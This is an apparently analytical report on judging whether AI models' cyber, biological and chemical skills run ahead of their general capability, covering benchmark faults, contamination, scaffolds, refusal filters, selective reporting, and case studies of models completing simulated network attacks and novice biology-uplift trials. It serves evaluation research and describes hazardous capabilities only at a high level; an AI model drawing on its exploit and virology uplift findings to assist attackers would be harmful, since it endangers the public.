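OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Some of these faults raise scores instead of lowering them. Human reviewers judged that in 9.4% of the tasks, the tests checked so little that incomplete solutions could pass.

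A benchmark fault that affects every model equally has little effect on the residuals, because the fit absorbs it as extra difficulty. False residuals appear when a fault lowers some models' scores more than others'. Epoch AI lowers the ceilings of two cybersecurity benchmarks before fitting. On ExploitGym, whose makers estimated that only 60–70% of the tasks are possible, it counts 65% as a perfect score, and any ceiling of 50% or more would have given similar results.

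Researchers can look for faulty questions by finding those that models are no more likely to get right when they do well on the others. Such a question may have a wrong answer key, faulty grading or ambiguous wording, or it may test something different from the rest. In *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) use this approach on three AI benchmarks. Their measure ranked a bad question as more suspicious than a good one 86–91% of the time.

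This method is risky when looking for spikes. Scores on a sound question that draws on a separate skill will also fail to track scores on the others, so an analyst who deletes that question may delete evidence of a departure. The paper warns that the measure may flag too many questions when a test covers several abilities, and recommends applying it within topics. An analyst should also read each flagged question before removing it.

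### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination means that a model saw test questions or their answers during training. OpenAI first suspected it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task did not mention, and the model recalled in its written reasoning the software release that introduced the parameter.

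OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different developers about each task, for up to 15 turns, to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Those 31 solved tasks account for about 6 percentage points. With a slope of 0.1, the difference between 74% and 80% is about 3.5 scale points, which is large enough to be mistaken for a modest strength in software engineering.

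Exposure to benchmark questions during training produces a residual only when some models have seen the questions more often than others. If all models have seen them equally often, the fit again assigns the benchmark a lower difficulty. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, which would inflate those models' scores on popular tests. Unequal exposure can also affect hacking benchmarks such as CyberGym, which consists of 1,507 historical software flaws, because the training data of newer models likely includes public discussion of old flaws.

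Kearns argues that, by the law of large numbers, many separate benchmarks should give a good estimate of a capability even if each has problems. This works when the errors are independent. But a model trained on a large collection of public hacking challenges could gain on several benchmarks at once, and averaging them would not remove that error.

### Tools, attempts and token budgets

Modern tests often run a model inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and lets it work through a task in many steps. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, changing only the scaffold can change the score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. If a developer builds a special scaffold for hacking and outsiders test its rivals with a basic one, the developer's model will appear unusually good at hacking.

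Less obvious settings also affect scores. The developer MiniMax reported that its model's score on a customer-service benchmark differed by 23 percentage points between two ways of connecting to the model. Some companies that host open-weight models cut answers short or return errors, which a careless tester may score as wrong answers. Anthropic found that when memory limits are strict, a brief surge in memory use can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

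The number of attempts can have a larger effect than any of these. A model that solves a task 20% of the time will solve it at least once in 16 independent attempts 97% of the time. The cybersecurity benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection allow one, eight, twelve or sixteen attempts. This variation does no harm as long as every model gets the same number of attempts on a given benchmark, because the benchmark's estimated difficulty adjusts.

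The same goes for the budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. For AISI's simulated networks, Epoch AI used only runs with a limit of 100 million tokens. It made an exception for GPT-4o, which had a limit of 10 million but had stopped improving long before reaching it.

Matching the set-up may hold some models back, because a scaffold that suits one may not suit another. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold good enough for comparing models, but recommends leading commercial products for finding out what the best models can do. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside auditors run both a standard set-up and the developer's own, and publish both results. The standard result is the better starting point for residuals, because a lead that appears only with the developer's scaffold may still be dangerous but isn't yet evidence that the model differs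 from its peers.

### Refusals counted as inability

Refusals hide departures in the fields where departures matter most. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that screened prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models. A prompt that triggered a filter got either a refusal or an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how refusals affected Fable 5's scores on independent tests. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that gap would be 24 scale points, more than the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

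Using a fallback model replaces one error with another, because the score then comes from a mixture of models and any lead or weakness of the new one looks smaller than it is. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work on a computer's command line, or 79.03% if tasks that used a fallback count as failures. A fallback was used on 23 of the 267 tasks, and the two percentages imply that it helped to pass 16 of them. Neither percentage is the score the new model would have had if it had tried every task without a fallback.

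Leaving out the refused tasks doesn't solve the problem either, because they are not a random sample. Filters are most likely to block the tasks that best reveal a hazardous skill. Refusals can also come after the model has begun its analysis, as most did on several benchmarks in the biology tests that the company LatchBio describes in *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*.

For hazardous skills, the right version of a model to test is one that does not refuse, because a residual is meant to measure ability, and filters can fail or change. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations (2025)* recommends testing such a version, and training one specially if none exists. The Batch objects that the score would describe a model the public can't use, which is a good objection if the aim is to advise customers rather than to measure ability.

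### Selective reporting and the luckiest field

Epoch AI warns that developers may choose to publish results that make their models look good. It tries to reduce this bias by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards. This is harder in cybersecurity, where many of the scores come from developers' reports. One benchmark belongs to XBOW, a security company with early access to Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI could not confirm how XBOW ran it.

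An honest analyst can produce the same bias by looking at many fields and reporting the most striking one. Suppose a model has no real departures, and its residual in each field is random noise with a standard deviation of 4 scale points. Among 20 fields, the largest residual will average about 1.9 standard deviations above zero, or 7.5 points, which is almost as large as the 8-point lead in the earlier worked example.

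| Independent comparisons | Expected largest residual, in standard deviations | In scale points | Chance that at least one 90% interval lies entirely above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 23% |
| 20 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 64% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 10.0 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 13.0 | Almost 100% |

Comparing 50 models in 20 fields gives 1,000 residuals, and the largest should be about 13 points from noise alone. One remedy is to count a residual as a real departure only if it exceeds 2.8 standard deviations, or about 11 points, which keeps the chance of any false alarm among 20 fields at 5%. But a real lead of 8 points would then usually be missed.

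Testing the model again on new tasks is usually better. If the first residual was pure luck, the expected residual on the new tasks is zero, however large the first one was. An evaluator who chose the field before seeing any scores doesn't need the stricter threshold, which is a good reason to decide in advance which hazardous skills to examine.

### When to call a residual a spike

These steps guard against most of the errors above. A residual that fails one of them may still be real, and if the skill is hazardous, such a residual is a reason for more testing.

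1. Name the field before looking at the scores. Otherwise, count every field and model in the comparison and raise the threshold to match.
2. Use at least three benchmarks from different makers, with different kinds of tasks, on which the model scores between 5% and 95% of the true ceiling. With three, fewer than 4% of the bootstrap lists consist only of the lowest result, so no single test determines the lower end of the interval.
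3. Give the model and its peers the same tools, attempts and token budgets, and use versions that do not refuse.
4. Calculate the general score without the field's own benchmarks, and subtract it from the domain score in every bootstrap sample. The 90% interval for this difference should lie entirely above zero.
5. Repeat the comparison on new, unpublished tasks. The lead should still be there, though it will probably be somewhat smaller, because luck usually contributes to the first result that attracts attention.

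## Do models exploit software better than their general capability predicts?

At least one model very probably exploits software better than its general capability predicts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend in tests of exploiting software, but probably only one or two months ahead in general capability. Anthropic did not release it to the public, largely because of these skills. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), only a limited set of partners that maintain important software received access, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

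### Seven months ahead

Epoch AI measured how far ahead of trend two models were on its Cyber ECI, where the best scores had risen roughly linearly since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), so the trend would have reached its score in about November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

The overlap between the two intervals is weak evidence that the models were equally good, because both leads depend on the same trend line. If the line is too low, both leads are too large by a similar amount, and the difference between them hardly changes.

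Much of Mythos Preview's gain came from four sets of tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in a browser component and scores how far it gets towards controlling the program. ExploitGym uses 898 flaws in browsers, operating systems and other software. SCONE-Bench, which Anthropic made, contains 405 smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency) that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The fourth set is AISI's simulated networks, on which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish.

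Another test of complete attacks, made by the security company Irregular, supports the same conclusion. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of the runs. Claude Opus 4.8, a later model that Anthropic did release to the public, completed 16.6%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed none.

### Two versions and two impressions

Outside testers evaluated two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, and the early one was not much better than GPT-5.5. AISI tried both checkpoints on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take an expert more than 10 hours to complete. The early checkpoint completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 did so in 2 according to *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from May 2026, and in 3 according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

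The later checkpoint, which Anthropic's partners received in April, completed the network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no other model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are so few that, if the two checkpoints had been equally good, the later one would still have come out at least this far ahead on The Last Ones about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result and the April version's high score on ExploitBench make luck a less likely explanation. Still, anyone who had seen only the first set of results had good reason to think Anthropic was exaggerating.

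### The sceptics' case

*How good is Mythos?* gives the most careful version of that view. It pools the cybersecurity results available in early May and estimates that Mythos Preview was only 0.75 months ahead of the trend and that GPT-5.5 was 1.36 months ahead. Even the 90th percentile of the estimate for Mythos Preview was only 2.6 months.

The best evidence that models' skill at exploiting software is on trend comes from CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in open-source software. Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, almost exactly what the trend predicted, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Mythos Preview was also on trend in CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark. Even its completion of The Last Ones was a smaller advance than it sounded, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt.

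Anthropic recommends CyberGym in its system card as more informative than older hacking puzzles. Mythos Preview had solved all 35 puzzles that Anthropic ran from one such set, in all ten trials.

But CyberGym was probably near its ceiling too. A model gets credit only if it crashes the program through the specific flaw described, and Epoch AI notes that the instructions don't make this very clear. When any crash counts, the best models succeed more than 95% of the time. So some of the failures under the stricter rule are misunderstandings of the task, which a better hacker would make just as often.

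CTI-REALM is the only one of Epoch AI's cybersecurity benchmarks that explicitly tests defence. Models read reports about threats and write rules for detecting them. A model could easily be on trend at this and far ahead at developing exploits. The published result is also for the early checkpoint.

*How good is Mythos?* pools the benchmarks by taking the median lead, which barely moves if a few tests show very large gains. This protects the estimate against one faulty benchmark, but it also hides a jump when most of the tests are saturated or measure something else. Epoch AI's estimate is more convincing because it includes the April checkpoint and newer tests that were not yet saturated.

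The sceptics have a better argument about cost. GPT-5.5 was four to five times cheaper per token than Mythos Preview, so it might have achieved more on the same budget. This matters for judging how much damage an attacker with little money could do. It matters less for judging whether Mythos Preview had an unusual skill, because the price per token depends on the model's size and the developer's business as well as the model's ability.

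### Exploiting a flaw and finding one

Anthropic claimed a leap in both vulnerability discovery (finding a weakness in software) and exploit development (turning a known weakness into a way to make the software do something it shouldn't). An attacker needs both skills. Nearly all the benchmarks above measure exploit development, where the jump is clear.

The evidence on finding flaws looks just as dramatic at first. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded in the software of 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The increase began when Mythos Preview came out.

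But spending also rose. Project Glasswing offered partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and OpenAI had a similar programme. Suppose a company used to find 10 flaws a month for $10,000 and now finds 36 for $100,000. It finds 3.6 times as many flaws, but almost two-thirds fewer per dollar. The new model might be better, worse or no different, and someone would have to run the old and new models on the same code with the same budget to find out.

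The partners' reports are favourable but hard to compare. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that leading models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but that claim also covered OpenAI's models. Neither report shows what the previous generation of models would have found with the same effort.

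Some evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at this. AISLE, a startup, says that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic cited when advertising Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large body of code, so this doesn't prove that small models could have found the flaws on their own.

The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had reportedly run several AI scanners on their code before trying Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was notably better than the earlier tools. The test was hard because those tools had already caught the flaws that were easy to find, but a large improvement in finding flaws should still have been visible.

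Mythos Preview does seem to raise fewer false alarms. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the model's skill at developing exploits, because a working exploit shows that a suspected flaw is real. Some of the practical improvement in finding flaws may therefore come from this one unusual skill, which could account for most of what the partners noticed.

### A departure or a general jump?

Anthropic's figures suggest that Mythos Preview improved at much more than hacking. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It found that its models' rate of improvement had risen to between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where it divided earlier models from later ones. The highest figure is weak evidence because the later group contains only Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which are two months apart.

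Distance from the trend is a better measure. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 fits a line to the company's eight leading models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, which is about 5 months of progress (5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years). Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, having deliberately reduced the newer model's cyber skills. Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above the line.

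Compared with those 5 months, most of the 7-month jump in cybersecurity looks like part of a general jump. But the general jump shrinks when the comparison includes other developers. *How good is Mythos?* estimates a public ECI of 160.35 for Mythos Preview, about 1 month ahead of the trend for all developers, with a range from 1 month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing a faulty software benchmark and adding several others gives 161.5, or 2 months ahead. Converting Anthropic's own score to the public scale gives 161, or 1.6 months ahead. The writer Ramez Naam also converted Anthropic's scores and got a less impressive jump than Anthropic's chart shows, though at least one of the converted scores does not match its public value.

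Part of the disagreement comes from which models are compared. The three estimates imply that the best models from all developers were gaining a little over 1 point a month, about the same pace as Anthropic's, and that their trend line stood at roughly 159 in April. Anthropic's own trend line was lower, at about 157.5, based on Opus 4.6's public ECI of 155.2 in February and two more months of growth at 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview, at 161, was therefore 3.5 points above Anthropic's trend but only about 2 points above the trend for all developers, so some of the apparent acceleration was Anthropic catching up.

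The rest comes from the benchmarks, since the lead over Anthropic's path is 5.8 points on its internal index and 3.5 on the public one. These figures are rough because the two indices aren't on exactly the same scale. Anthropic warns that the result is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks and that few of its benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. If many of the internal benchmarks involve programming or security, part of a special strength is also included in the index's measure of general capability.

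The baseline with all developers is the right one here because Epoch AI's cyber trend also includes other developers' models. Comparing 7 months with 5 would compare a lead over the whole industry with a lead over Anthropic's own earlier models.

| Test | Mythos Preview's lead over the trend |
|---|---|
| Cyber ECI | 7 months |
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | About 3 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 1.6 months |
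| Humanity's Last Exam, without web search | 1.2 months |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | About zero |
| General ECI, estimated | 1 to 2 months |

The cyber lead is clearly the largest in the table, and it leaves a residual of 5 or 6 months. If the cyber trend rises about as fast as the general one, the residual equals 6 or 7 points on the capability scale. If both ranges are 90% intervals with independent errors, the interval for the difference starts just above zero. A departure is by far the most likely explanation, but a general jump with some luck in the cyber tests is still possible.

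*How good is Mythos?* also objects that other models enter the trend on the date they became generally available, whereas Mythos Preview enters on the day it was announced. Dating it two months later would shorten both its general lead and its cyber lead by two months, so the residual would stay the same.

It is less clear that the residual is specific to cybersecurity. Developing an exploit is largely programming, and Claude models have usually been stronger in software engineering than their general capability predicts. A 3-month lead on SWE-bench Pro would fit this pattern and leave perhaps 4 months of the residual specific to exploits. However, Anthropic's checks suggest that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the benchmark's solutions, so its true lead in software could be smaller.

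The table omits SWE-bench Verified, although Mythos Preview was 10 months ahead of the trend on it, a larger lead than in cybersecurity. Scores on that benchmark had barely changed for nearly a year, and when a trend is flat, a modest gain puts a model many months ahead of it. This problem affects the Cyber ECI less because it combines many tests and had been rising steadily.

Anthropic drew attention to cybersecurity because the results there stood out, so some of the apparent initial lead may have been luck. ExploitBench and ExploitGym are a partial check, because they came out after the early comparisons and Mythos Preview also did very well on them.

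### GPT-6 Astra and Zero Energy

General capability has since kept improving at close to its old pace. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 on the general index in October, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which tied for first. Extending the trend line for all developers from April, at a little over a point a month, gives about the same level.

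Progress on simulated networks looks much faster. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the institute's hardest network so far, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI tested them.

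| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These jumps are hard to predict, even for the people who build the tests. Henry de Zoete, the head of AISI, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The test conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Switching off the safeguards doesn't matter in a test of ability, but the lack of defenders and the error are good reasons not to assume that the model could break into a well-defended company. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, though, the error can't explain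 why it failed and its successors succeeded.

A rise in success rate from 0% to 100% also exaggerates the underlying gain. Suppose an attack has 30 steps and a model must get every one right. If the model has a 90% chance of success at each step, it will complete the attack 4% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to 74%, and at 99.9%, to 97%. Real steps are not independent and a model can often retry, but steady improvement can still look sudden when only complete attacks count. The average number of steps completed would be more informative.

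Time and cost are also informative, particularly once every run succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra had the same success rate on Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in about a third of the time and for about 40% of the cost.

We can't yet tell from Zero Energy whether either model departs from the general factor, because AISI has so far reported results only for OpenAI's models. The natural comparison is Claude Opus 5.5, which had the same general score as GPT-6 Astra in October. If Opus 5.5 also solves the network every time, GPT-6 Astra's result mainly reflects general progress. If Opus 5.5 fails, that would be good evidence that GPT-6 Astra exploits software better than its general capability predicts.

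OpenAI's own figures for GPT-6 Astra are some evidence that it exploits software better than its general capability predicts. *GPT-6 Astra*, a summary of the launch results by the company noze, reports that the model did best against its rivals in offensive security. It came third on an index of coding agents and last among the models compared on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, 39.0% on a new version built from flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Only about 65% of ExploitGym's tasks are possible, so the model got about two-thirds of the achievable score there.

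The drop from 100% to 39.0% has at least two possible causes. The new flaws may be harder to exploit, or GPT-6 Astra's training data may have included discussions of the old ones. Other models' scores on the new version would help distinguish between these causes.

Cybersecurity also consists of several skills, which can improve at different rates. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on three groups of short challenges. Average success rose from 94% for Sol to 100% for Astra in simulated network attacks, and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion. Astra reached the maximum score in the first two groups, so its true gains there could be larger than measured, whereas evasion left plenty of room for improvement. An overall cyber score would hide this difference, just as a general capability score can hide a spike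 in cybersecurity.

A model can be dangerous even if it exploits software no better than its general capability predicts. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as Critical if it can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, one level lower. AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical. Irregular agreed that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The disagreement is partly about how well protected a target must be to count toward a Critical rating.

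### Kimi K3 and the open-weight gap

Open-weight models seem to be worse at exploiting software than their general capability predicts. UK AISI and its US government counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model from Moonshot, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top US models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

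We can use the logistic formula to compare this with the general gap. The two scores' log-odds are ln(0.762/0.238) = 1.16 and ln(0.322/0.678) = −0.74, a difference of 1.9. Dividing by a benchmark slope of 0.1 gives a gap of 19 points on the capability scale. Epoch AI found an average general gap of 8 points between the best open-weight and closed models in the first months of 2026. The cyber gap would be that small only if the slope were about 0.24, which is steeper than ARC-AGI's. Kimi K3 therefore looks weaker at cybersecurity than its general capability implies, unless its own general gap was much larger than the average.

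The difference is smaller when measured in months. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about 4 months behind in general capability. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that the best open-weight model on the Cyber ECI, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier.

UK AISI's own tests gave a slightly shorter lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cybersecurity when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. The low end of AISI's current range, 4 months, equals the general lag, so open-weight models may have no special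 weakness in cybersecurity on AISI's tests.

The general lag may also be too short. Epoch AI suspects that tuning to popular benchmarks has inflated open-weight models' general scores. If so, a less familiar test would show a longer lag whatever it measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about 7 months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, a skill unrelated to hacking. This result fits inflated general scores at least as well as it fits a weakness in cybersecurity.

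The jump by Mythos Preview complicates the measurement further. It scored far above every earlier model, so any open-weight model that scores between Mythos Preview and the best earlier model gets a date close to April 2026, whether it is near the top of that gap or the bottom. Two such models could have the same lag in months and very different abilities. For the same reason, part of the open-weight shortfall results from the closed models' spike.

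Developers can also lower a model's hacking skill on purpose. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). If that worked, the model should have a larger negative residual in cybersecurity than Kimi K3. Its low score would then result from Moonshot's choice and would not reliably predict how well the next open-weight model will hack.

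## Do biological, chemical and persuasive skills follow general capability?

Models with higher general capability usually know more about hazardous biology and chemistry, but among leading models, the more capable ones are not reliably more persuasive. It is less clear whether more capable models give more practical help in a laboratory, because the large trials so far cover only one generation of models.

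### Hazardous knowledge

The simplest test is to correlate scores on a hazard benchmark with the general factor across many models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this for a wide range of safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*. They worried that developers could easily present ordinary capability gains as safety progress if a safety benchmark mostly measures capability.

The first principal component of 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks explained 71% of the variance, and each model's position on this component served as its capability score. The models were then ranked by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and the two rankings were correlated.

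Ren and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge close to what someone would need to cause serious harm, but leave out anything too sensitive to publish. The researchers reversed the scores so that a higher number meant a safer model. These reversed scores had correlations with capability of −0.88 for biology, −0.81 for chemistry and −0.86 for cybersecurity, so more capable models tended to have more hazardous knowledge in all three fields.

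WMDP's correlations with the general factor are about as strong as those of ordinary benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics or common sense. If a component explains 71% of the variance, a typical benchmark used to compute it has a correlation of about 0.84 with it (the square root of 0.71). The method doesn't automatically produce high correlations. Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals) had correlations of only −0.28 to −0.43 with capability.

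But the wide range of model sizes in the sample, from half a billion to more than 50 billion parameters, probably inflates these correlations.

Newer data suggest that models with more scientific knowledge also have more hazardous knowledge. In the four-ability extension of the ECI, WMDP's biology and chemistry questions help define the same ability as ordinary graduate-level science questions. If hazardous knowledge were a separate ability, we would expect scores on the WMDP questions to diverge from scores on other science questions.

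### Practical knowledge of virology

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is closer to real laboratory work than WMDP. Its questions cover laboratory methods and why experiments fail, and they exclude explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

This rule lowers scores and widens the differences between them. Someone who judges each of six statements correctly 78% of the time will get only 22% of questions right, if the errors are independent. At 90% per statement, the score is 53%. Experts average about 22% on the VCT, and several recent models score above 50%, so the models' advantage on each statement may be much smaller than the gap in scores.

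*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2025 the best reasoning model already outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even within their own specialities.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models, including the company's own Beam, on the VCT and four other tests. The table lists scores for Beam and Kimi K3, and a reference score for human experts where one exists.

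| Test | Questions | Experts | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |
| VCT, questions without images | 107 | 21.1% | 52.0% | 50.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61.0% | 60.0% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 408 | – | 62.4% | 77.0% |

Kimi K3 scored about 10 points higher than Beam in general biology, but slightly lower in virology and pathogens. Refusals probably don't explain this reversal. On a separate set of high-risk biological requests, Beam refused 65% and Kimi K3 no more than 36%, so refusals should have lowered Beam's scores more.

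Beam may have a modest relative strength in virology, but the result could also be luck. A score based on about 100 questions has a standard error of roughly 5 points, and this pair of models was picked out only after all the results were known.

The chemistry gap is larger and rests on more questions, but the test format was different. Reflection compared the probabilities that each model gave to the four answer letters, without letting it reason first. A model that relies on long reasoning could score badly in this format even if it is good at chemistry.

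On the pathogen test, all 13 models scored between 48% and 61%, and the top five were within one point of each other. With scores this close, small errors change the ranking, so it is hard to tell how well general capability predicts that ranking. None of the results looks like the spike that Claude Mythos Preview showed in exploiting software.

The strongest closed models also seem to fit the general pattern. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested early versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with biological filters switched off. On tests of expert knowledge, GPT-5.5 was the best or among the few best models, and it beat every expert score. These results are not surprising for a leading general model. SecureBio considered the results on longer tasks strong but less conclusive.

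### Help for novices

Zhang and colleagues tested whether people without biological training could use the information the models provide. Ten people from non-technical fields answered written questions, alternating between tasks with and without language models. Another 47 people who could program worked on longer coding tasks, each person either with or without the models. Everyone could search the internet.

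The researchers report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, so reading it as a ratio of scores exaggerates the gain. Average accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%.

On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts without AI help scored 22.2%. But models working alone often did better than novices using them. On the molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25%, while a model alone scored 49%. A high benchmark score may therefore overstate how much a model helps an inexperienced user, even when all the work is on a computer.

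The gap was much wider in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models. Over eight weeks, the novices attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. Both groups could use the internet, and the models had no safety filters.

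Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The result is good evidence against a very large effect, but not against a moderate one.

Other results suggest a moderate benefit. When growing cells, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and the group with models succeeded about six days earlier. People with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When the tasks were pooled, models increased success on a typical task by an estimated factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

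The two trials used models from about the same period, so a difference in general capability is unlikely to explain why one found a large effect and the other did not. The difference in tasks is a better explanation. Laboratory work requires manual skill and choices about equipment, and participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models also often gave wrong answers in the task of analysing genetic sequences.

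Neither trial shows how quickly practical help increases with general capability, because measuring this would require repeating the same tasks with weaker and stronger models. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5. The best models have since gained more than 16 points on the ECI, so the trial's results are a poor guide to what models can do now.

A smaller trial did compare two models, but it had too few participants to answer the question. Reflection gave Beam to ten novices and Kimi K3 to another ten, and allowed them five hours to write a plan for a hazardous laboratory task. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but the median was zero in both groups. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

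A trial with ten people per model is too small to support Reflection's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. A safety assessment is partly about the rare person who succeeds, and that person's score would not show up in a median of zero. The score of 56 might be due to the model's help or to an unusually able participant, and researchers would need a larger trial to tell which.

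### Protein design and specialised models

General models can also acquire skills that used to belong to specialised ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 models design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected the designs to test.

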